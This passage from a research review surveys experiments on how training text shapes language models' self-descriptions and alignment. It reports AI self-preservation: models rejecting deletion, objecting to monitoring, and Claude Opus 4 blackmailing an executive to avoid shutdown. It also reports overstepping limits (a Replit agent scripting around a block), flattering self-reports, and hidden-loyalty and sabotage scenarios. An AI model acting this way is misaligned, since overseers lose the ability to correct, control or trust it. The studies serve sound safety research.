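| Parameters | Replace them and delete every copy | +45 |
| Running process | End it and let a new process take over | +52 |
| Model family | Delete all its other versions and planned successors | +27 |
| Objective | Replace it with another | +8 |
| Preferences | Replace them with others | +24 |

Hao and Ho also asked the models which three things they would carry over to a second deployment, and counted how often each version ranked its own "I" first and how often it included that "I" at all. Across five meanings, five models and three measures, 72 of the 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. In 14 of the 20 cases where a proposal would end something other than the model's "I", the altered versions rejected it less often than before, so the models had not simply become more likely to reject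 proposals in general.

A second experiment makes it harder to attribute the result to a few words in the training pairs. The operator proposes to shut the model down and delete its parameters, but an identical copy elsewhere will take over its work. Versions that identified with their parameters approved this 74% of the time, because the same parameters would survive in the copy. When an unrelated model would take over, they approved 18% of the time. Versions that identified with the running process, which would end either way, approved 11% of the time when the copy would take over and 5% when the unrelated model would.

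The training pairs didn't teach the models that ending is bad, so the models must have learned this from the rest of their training data, which is full of text about people who would rather not die. The two processes probably work together here. The new description changes which event counts as an ending, and the model then predicts how a character facing its own end would respond.

The models were also answering hypothetical questions, without tools or any power to stop a deletion. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The comparison is especially unreliable for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which before training gave a decision on the parameter question in only 9 of 64 attempts and otherwise declined to answer.

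The experiment also doesn't show confirmation-seeking. A model that refuses to let someone delete its parameters is protecting the thing it has learned to call itself, whereas Swann's participants protect an opinion about themselves by influencing what other people think. Hao and Ho came closer to testing for confirmation-seeking when they let the models configure a successor. One option was a successor that was not the model's own "I" but had learned the same idea of what "I" means. Versions that identified with their family, objective or preferences chose it only 2% or 3% of the time. They nearly always chose a successor that shared what they identified with, but the unaltered models had shown much the same pattern.

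Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim that they were conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the models then produced objections to people monitoring their reasoning, expressions of sadness about being shut down, and requests for lasting memory, more autonomy and moral consideration. None of these statements appeared in their training text. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in two openly available models.

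Claiming to be conscious seems to have led the model to adopt much of what people associate with consciousness. This self-description spread mainly to its other statements and less to its behavior, as when an assistant expresses sadness about shutdown but keeps working as before.

### Whether the description is about the model

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the self-description. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied the self-descriptions that models produce without such training and asked whether they are about the particular model at all.

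Researchers tested whether language models can predict their own behavior. For example, a model answers exam questions in many subjects, and a user pushes back on the correct answers. The researchers record how often the model gives in on each subject and separately ask it how often it would. If it knows its own tendencies, it should predict higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more. The researchers did this for nine sets of tests, on topics including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent, with twelve models (some of them the same model with and without extra reasoning).

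A model might predict its own behaviour correctly because it knows how chatbots generally behave, much as anyone could guess that a given teenager sleeps late. To control for this, the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour just as well.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual behaviour |
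|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| How the other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The newest and largest models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On the tests of whether agents break their operators' policies, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so the poor predictions were not simply a result of models behaving alike. The models' predictions about themselves did beat their predictions about AI in general on those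 tests, but the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.22.

The one consistent effect of mentioning the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models put their own rates about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models share a picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If they are right, this lends some support to Turner's premise, because text about AI in general would shape that picture. But the picture is favourable, so a model that had absorbed bad habits from fiction might still describe itself as honest, and asking it would be a poor way to detect those habits.

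The results do not contradict Hao and Ho's. A few lessons about what "I" means can change a model's answers to dilemmas about its own deletion, even though the model's description of itself poorly predicts how it behaves in an argument over an exam question.

"Self-image" is a misleading term here. In Swann's 1989 experiments, students rated themselves against others their age, and the theory concerns how people think they differ from others. Ruth's belief that she is disorganised sets her apart from her colleagues. A model's descriptions of itself are closer to a belief she might hold about her whole profession, with some flattery added when she is asked about herself. Contradicting that belief would mean disputing a generalisation, and there is little sign yet that models have individual self-views to verify.

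Developers could try to give a model a self-image by training it on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, which learned to predict the behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training.

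## Experiments that change what models read about AI

Researchers can test whether text about AI makes a model worse by training several models on data that differs only in that text. This is expensive because each model has to be trained from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) presents the first controlled experiment of this kind, using models small enough to cost about $35,000 each.

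### Four versions of the training text

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The researchers pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The filter dropped any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

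The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus invented accounts of an AI facing a difficult choice. Other language models wrote these accounts as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and the accounts made up about 1% of the training text. In one model's training text, the AIs chose badly, and in the other's, they chose well and explained why.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The invented accounts covered only the situations in the article questions, with thousands for each situation. The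 textbook questions therefore show whether a model's choices carry over to situations the accounts did not cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would pick the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model picked it only slightly less often, and training on accounts of misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points, to the level of guessing. This is weak evidence of harm, because the rise did not appear on the textbook questions and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. They asked every question in eight formats, but this measures how much the wording matters, not how much two identically trained models would differ.

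The accounts of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. But those questions have the same two-option format as the others, so the model did not have to generalize much.

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is the most relevant to Turner's hypothesis, because it is the only one in which the researchers varied text that people had really written. Filtering out text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, including technical documents about neural networks and a news report on a public discussion of military ethics. The result shows that ordinary text about AI made this model more misaligned, but not that the stories about murderous computers were responsible.

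It is also unclear why filtering helps. The filtered model's answers on a personality test were closer to random, and Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI behaves. But that alone would push its score on the two-option questions towards 50%, and it scored 31%. Perhaps it answered as a person would, which would fit the idea that a model predicts a character.

The researchers also midtrained models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and on other stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. The fiction helped much less than the short accounts. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and a loyal companion on a raft has little to do with designing a successor. Some of the improvement to 9% may therefore depend on how closely the accounts resembled the questions.

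### What post-training changed

Developers don't release models straight after midtraining, so Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, on 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained some versions on the invented accounts only late, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table again shows results on the article questions. For the last column, the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

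| Training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI, extra stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, extra stage only | 1% | 9% |

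Some of the improvement came from the instruction. When the researchers told the post-trained models only that they were AI assistants, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 41% of the time, only slightly less often than before post-training.

Surprisingly, the model in the third row, which trained on accounts of misaligned AI throughout, ended up better than the ordinary one (21% compared with 34%), and the gap was slightly larger on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly, as earlier work found with offensive text. The same model had already puzzled them by improving early in midtraining, while it was still training on accounts of misaligned AI at the same rate.

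The same accounts did lasting damage when they were added late in training. Text near the end of training seems to have more influence, since 500 million tokens in the extra stage moved the scores further than 5 billion spread over all of training. Real articles and films about dangerous AI are spread through the pretraining text, so the model trained on such accounts throughout is better evidence of their effect. On that evidence, extra negative accounts of AI did no harm in the end, although the ordinary model was still somewhat worse than the filtered one.

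The researchers also gave the test to three openly available models of about the same size. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, these models chose the misaligned action 8%, 13% and 19% of the time. The best of them did as well as the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI. The three models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a developer who starts from ordinary text can get good scores by other means, such as post-training.

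Post-training might only hide what a model learned earlier, so the earlier behavior could return if a customer trained the model further. To test this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on 1.9 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The scores stayed roughly the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport. Such training is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and it did so in all four. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one version recommended censorship. The model that had trained on accounts of well-behaved AI had no consistent advantage.

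### The case that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project expects later training to matter far more than pretraining. For example, Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, an interest most people who wrote the internet don't share. When it does something its developers did not intend, such as flattering users, the cause is usually what post-training rewarded.

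The forecasters expect this to become more true as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. They think this training will create bad habits of its own. They cite an AI agent on the coding service Replit that edited a file after people had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

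The forecasters accept that a model can come to behave as it is described. In Hu's 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a version of Claude trained on invented documents about Claude cheating at its tasks became more likely to cheat than one trained on documents about Claude never cheating. But even simple post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference. The forecasters also point out that the documents were concentrated together after pretraining, which makes them far more influential than the same words scattered across the internet. The results for late accounts in Tice and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this.

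Their main claim is harder to check against that experiment. The gap between the ordinary and filtered models narrowed after post-training, but the advantage of the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI stayed at about 25 points. However, Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on hard problems, and most of their safety examples concerned users asking for dangerous or offensive material. Their post-training taught the models little about AIs seizing power or deceiving their developers, so it is not surprising that the effects of the earlier text persisted.

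### The same accounts in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test with heavier post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had sold. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' accounts of well-behaved AI and another on as many accounts of misaligned AI, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through post-training that included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the accounts.

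As expected, the copy trained on text about well-behaved AI scored best on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI scored worst. The differences were smaller than those among the small models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies also scored much better than the small models, which left less room for a gap.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the accounts. OpenAI ran seven sets of chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and one in which a model can use blackmail to avoid replacement. The two copies trained on the accounts scored about the same on most of these. The copy trained on well-behaved AI did better on the blackmail test, and the copy trained on misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did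 at least as well as the copy that had not trained on the accounts.

The researchers also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average across these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

Accounts of bad behaviour helped as much as accounts of good behaviour, which is odd. OpenAI suggests that both make the subject more prominent in the model, so that it picks up good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues explain their own surprising result in a similar way. Another possibility is that a model trained on thousands of accounts of AI safety tests gets better at recognising such tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers did not measure this.

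The experiment is good evidence that the effect of such text can fade, but it tested only one kind of text, in one amount, at one point in training. It also didn't test the effect of removing the stories people have actually written, since all three copies had already finished pretraining on ordinary text.

### An invented world with two motives

All of these results are mixed up with what the models had already learned about AI. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, avoided most of this problem by inventing a world. In the Veyrassa Sea Circuit, AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had little work that year, or it can hire the cheapest crew. Nobody had written about this place before, so the researchers controlled nearly everything the models knew about it.

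Researchers midtrained models with up to 110 billion parameters, some on documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who save money. All the models then learned to choose crews from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases in which the two conflicted. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the documents about saving money. Both versions learned from the same examples, so the difference came from the documents.

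Then the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first version followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The 164 changed examples made up just 2% of the total, but they were the only ones that showed which motive the job called for, and they all supported the same one. The other 8,028 fitted either motive. A new employee who has read the company charter and then sees her manager ignore it every time it costs money would probably reach the same conclusion. The result is still discouraging for developers, who cannot check every training example and may well include a few that reward the wrong thing.

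The models that had stopped following the charter could still describe its clauses when the researchers asked about it in conversation, and they endorsed it about as often as the models that still followed it. A model's behavior can therefore stop matching its stated values after very little training.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Five clauses of the charter came up in the examples, and two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised obedience to those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when they also removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters because developers hope midtraining will cover situations they cannot foresee and so cannot demonstrate.

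Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In one model, the charter documents gave an advantage of 34% when the researchers taught the job by example, but only 8% when they rewarded correct choices. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew.

A scenario about an imaginary shipping office is very different from one in which an AI deceives its makers, and the researchers mostly ran each condition once. They also think the leading companies may have better methods. But this experiment isolates how easily later training overrides a motive learned from documents, which the others cannot do.

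### Where the blackmail came from

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic published in 2025. An AI that monitors a company's email finds out that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 is the AI Futures Project's example of a well-behaved model, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

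In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other skills might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible.

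The researchers have several reasons to think that Claude's safety training did not cause the misbehaviour. At the time, nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tool use, so it taught the model little about how to act as an agent with access to someone's inbox. When the researchers gave a smaller model a reduced version of the training, its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. They could also improve the model's behaviour by training it on different documents first and leaving the later training unchanged.

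In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers think that the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and writes what an AI would do next. Safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that behaviour only partly carried over to an AI with another name.

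To change what the model expected of AIs in general, researchers had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories were plainly fictional and were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

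Some of the stories portrayed AIs with good "mental health", which set boundaries, handled criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, but the researchers used only training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the documents.

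### Whether the stories caused the fault

Press reports treated this as proof that science fiction had taught Claude to blackmail people, and Anthropic encouraged that reading. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

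The experiments show that other stories help, but not that stories caused the fault. A remedy can work regardless of what caused the problem, and the researchers did not remove stories about evil AI to see whether the blackmail stopped.

The remedy does not have to involve stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Across three tests, including blackmail, this reduced misbehaviour from 22% to close to zero. By the reasoning in the headlines, this result would mean that a lack of good advice had caused the misbehaviour, but a remedy can work without revealing the cause.

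Human fiction is also a plausible source. A threatened character discovering an affair in someone's inbox is a familiar opening for a thriller, and most characters who exploit such a secret are people. Bronson Schoen's point about the man dying of thirst applies here as well. The effect of names suggests that Claude expects worse of other AIs than of itself, but it doesn't show where that expectation came from.

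Tice and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They filtered text about AI out of a model's training data and found that the model made fewer misaligned choices. But their models were too small to work as agents, so they could not test for blackmail. Someone would need to train a capable model without the hostile stories, leaving in neutral text about AI and thrillers about people, and then show it Kyle's emails.

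Anthropic has tried to give Claude a picture of itself that does not depend on older ideas of AI. According to the essay *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats Claude as a "novel entity", not as something like a human or any other AI. If a model accepts this, a story about HAL 9000 is no longer evidence about how it should behave. The constitution also warns that training may leave Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values it isn't aware of, and gives this as a reason for people to keep enough control to correct it.

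A model taught these ideas may not apply them to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that, even after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They take this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character.

Later Claude models have done much better, and Anthropic reports that every model starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of improvement, because Anthropic trained both on very similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved fairly often in situations very unlike them. The later models' scores are more convincing because Anthropic did not train those models that way.

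### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because some tests were closer to the training text than others. Tice and colleagues tested their models on questions that closely matched the accounts, and even their textbook questions had the same form. When OpenAI used the same questions, its results came out in the same order. The effect disappeared only on chat and agent tests, which Tice and colleagues' small models could not have attempted.

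The content of Anthropic's stories may explain why they worked on blackmail, which they never mentioned. Distance does not explain it. Most of Tice and colleagues' accounts described an AI making a particular choice in a particular situation, whereas Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the reasons behind its conduct. In Anthropic's other experiments, examples of good behaviour helped much more when the assistant also explained its values. But Tice and colleagues' accounts gave reasons too, and their fiction about virtuous characters did poorly, so the difference in content cannot be the full explanation.

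The later training also differed in amount and direction. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and preserved the gains. In the invented shipping office, the documents determined the model's behaviour when the later examples did not show what to do, but lost their influence when a few examples showed the opposite. Claude's blackmail fits this pattern, because its safety training had not settled how an agent should behave. OpenAI's result fits less well, because mathematics and coding problems do not seem to teach a model whether to deceive people, yet training on them made the three copies behave alike. Scores on most of the chat tests rose during that training, so it may have taught the models more about good conduct than its subject matter suggests.

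Model size does not seem to explain the differences in results, even though the largest effects came from the smallest models. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect at any dose on a model with 4 billion parameters but a clear effect on larger ones. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also found no simple trend with size. Several of the researchers on that paper had worked on Tice and colleagues' experiment, and one, a researcher at OpenAI, had worked on the March test.

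Researchers midtrained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AIs that behave badly only in a special research mode, which the documents marked with an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice while telling it that it was in that mode, so that it would connect the bad advice with the mode and not with itself. When they tested it without the invented word, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%.

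The method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the training settings, such as how fast the model learns and how long it trains. An ordinary written instruction asking for harmful advice during fine-tuning also worked better than the invented word. If settings matter this much, a single failure like OpenAI's may mean only that the researchers did not find the right ones, and a single success may be partly luck.

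## Whether models defend a self-image against correction

A person who thinks badly of herself can maintain that opinion by seeking out critics, arguing with admirers, doubting compliments and marrying someone who shares it. Training can give a language model a description of itself, but the model resembles her only if it then acts to protect that description.

### Choosing critics

Chatbots do not usually choose who evaluates them, because users bring the requests and developers choose the tests. Researchers have instead measured related things, such as models' stated preferences about which qualities to have and how models grade their own work.

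Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, for every pair among 32 qualities adapted from psychologists' questionnaires. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons and clarity about the model's own preferences won 80%. The eight self-esteem qualities won about 26% on average, and pride came last with 10%.

Swann's participants might have answered similarly, since many preferred an evaluator who understood them to one who admired them. But the models may simply have learned that assistants should be modest. Google's Gemma 4 chose "satisfaction with what it is" in 8% of comparisons when the update was for itself and in 42% when it was for another AI assistant. Two of the four models reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the options swapped places. All 32 qualities were desirable, so no model could choose criticism.

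In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that handle both images and text graded their own and one another's conversations. Every model overmarked itself, by 2.6 points on average, even after adjusting for how good each model was and how lenient each grader was. A model's answers and marks tend to reflect the same idea of a good answer, which could explain this bias without self-enhancement. Gregg's inference account gives a similar explanation of why people find a critic accurate when he tells them what they already believe.

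Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) argue in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that models favour themselves because they identify with a name. They point out that if merely mentioning ChatGPT produced the effect, telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" should work about as well as telling it "You are ChatGPT".

Blandfort and Pawar found that models, like most people, describe themselves favourably. Whatever the cause, a model's preference for itself therefore cannot be used to distinguish self-enhancement from self-verification. Researchers would need a model with an unfavourable view of itself to tell the two apart.

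### Correcting people and explaining away contradictions

People who are sure of their self-views tend to object when someone misjudges them. Chatbots are better known for sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. A model that abandons a correct exam answer because someone pushes back seems unlikely to defend an unfavourable description of itself against a compliment, though nobody appears to have tested this.

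Models sometimes hold on to an identity. A post on the forum LessWrong, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, describes an experiment in which five models each received a description of what they were, such as a character or a single conversation. The description appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of a conversation. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. Some descriptions were deliberately contradictory. One described the model as this particular conversation and also described the conversation as interchangeable with others.

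On average, every coherent description scored higher than its contradictory counterpart. But models that had received a contradictory description rated it highest in 36 of the 48 set-ups and second highest in the rest. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 rated theirs highest every time, while GPT-5.2 and two Claude Opus models did so less often. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own description but sometimes excused them. In one answer it wrote that they "feel productive", and in another it decided that someone had planted them as a test and disregarded them. The post's author found no case of it making such excuses for the alternatives.

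This resembles the way people discount feedback that does not fit their self-view. However, the models had just received these identities, and developers train models to follow the system prompt. Grok often gave a description the highest rating because it matched the prompt. Most of the models were therefore defending an assigned role rather than a description of their own. GPT-5.2 mentioned its system prompt least and preferred a minimal description to all the others.

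### GPT-4o and the essays on Putin

In an experiment inspired by Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion. They often move towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with essays for and against Vladimir Putin. After each essay, they told the model to disregard the essay and rate Putin based on its broad knowledge.

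In their larger study, of 900 conversations, some prompts demanded a particular essay, and others said that GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The ratings were about 1.8 standard deviations higher after favourable essays than after hostile ones when the researchers demanded the essay, and 2.3 higher when they offered a choice. Another model rated the quality of the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they thought it was most likely mimicry and not evidence of consciousness.

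Cummins and colleagues disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, finding that an essay's slant moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. This suggests that the model responds to any text it is given. Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and offered new data that they say disprove the objection.

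Cummins and colleagues probably have the right explanation for most of the shift, because GPT-4o shifted a lot even when it had no choice, whereas people given no choice usually shift little. Their finding alone does not explain why choice made the shift larger. But training text includes many people who stand by their choices, as well as accounts of this experiment, so a model could produce the extra shift by predicting how such a person would answer.

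On either reading, the result is poor evidence that models defend a self-image. An opinion of Putin is not a self-view, and GPT-4o gave up its usual opinion after writing one essay. By contrast, Swann and Hill's participants kept their self-views when they could argue back.

### Retraining models that call themselves harmful

Developers mainly correct a model by training it further, so a model that defended its self-image should keep describing itself in the old way after retraining. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the same models on the same questions with correct answers.

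At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as one asking for the best way to make money from scams. They collected ten answers to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them for harm, and kept only the worst. They also asked the models about themselves in four ways. For example, a model might have to choose between the words "harmless" and "harmful", or answer an unrelated question after reading that harmless agents speak French and harmful ones speak German. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

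| Model | Measured harm: original, after wrong answers, after right answers | Self-rated harm: original, after wrong answers, after right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.00, 0.64, 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.00, 0.59, 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.63, 0.17 |
| Average | 0.07, 0.71, 0.43 | 0.02, 0.62, 0.14 |

The harmful models described themselves as harmful, but after retraining their average self-rated harm fell to 0.14, while their measured harm stayed at 0.43. Someone defending a negative self-view would show the opposite pattern, for example by still calling herself disorganised long after she had started meeting her deadlines. Most of the gap comes from the two smaller models, because the full-size one nearly recovered on both measures.

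The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time. Nearly every set of ten answers will then contain at least one. If retraining reduces harmful answers to one in ten, about 65% of the sets will still contain one, so a score based on the worst of ten falls by only about a third even though harmful answers have fallen by four fifths. The self-ratings are averages over hundreds of answers and do not have this problem, so the retrained models' descriptions of themselves may have been more accurate than the table suggests.

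The researchers also fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and then on secure ones. After the secure training, average measured harm fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and average self-rated harm from 0.36 to 0.23. In this experiment, the models' self-descriptions changed about as much as their behavior.

Alternatively, a model trained to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer when asked what it is like. It might then call itself harmful however it behaved, and call itself harmless again once it had learned to answer correctly. This would help explain why self-ratings changed much more in the trivia models than in the coding models. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that models may learn to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

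Retraining also differs from a compliment because it changes the model's parameters directly, and a model learning from prepared answers cannot reply. It could resist only if its own output affected the training, as in reinforcement learning, where it might behave well to avoid further change. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier research in which models behaved as expected when observed and differently when they seemed not to be. Behaving well to avoid change would defend the model's values or goals, which need not include any opinion of itself.

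### Entrenchment without a motive

Some training makes a model's existing habits harder to change. In consistency training, developers train a model to give consistent answers. For example, the model might write three answers to a question, and the developers then train it on the one it was most confident of. This is cheap because it needs no human-written answers, but the method doesn't check whether the chosen answer is good.

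Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned openly available models to have one of four faults, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again.

| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow bad advice | 160 | 72% |
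| Cheating on tests of its work | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong sums | 174 | 25% |

Consistency training therefore entrenched only one of the four faults. Africa and Mani attribute this to differences in how stable the faults are. A model can cheat on a test in many ways, so its answers vary, whereas sycophantic answers nearly always follow the same pattern of agreement and praise.

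A simplified version of the method shows how this works. Suppose a model agrees with a user's wrong sum 70% of the time, and developers have it answer three times and train it on the majority answer. At least two of the three answers will agree with the user 78% of the time. If the model learns this perfectly and the developers repeat the process, the figure rises to 88% and then 96%. A model that starts at 30% goes to 22%, 12% and 4%. The more common habit takes over even if the model has no desire to keep it.

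When Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer to each question, without selecting among answers, cheating and broad misbehaviour still became less common in most runs, while sycophancy hardly changed. Selection therefore seems to matter mainly for sycophancy. Sycophancy also grew by about 20 percentage points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but on average did not grow in versions already trained to follow instructions. This is less worrying for finished assistants, though the researchers warn that developers may use consistency training at an earlier stage.

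Models can also drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this "elasticity". They start from the fact that a model which predicts a text well can also compress it well, and that a model of limited size has to share its capacity among everything it learns. They then ask what happens when a small amount of new training disturbs a model that has learned from a large dataset and a small one. Their theory says that for each dataset

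size of the dataset × loss of fit to it ≈ a constant

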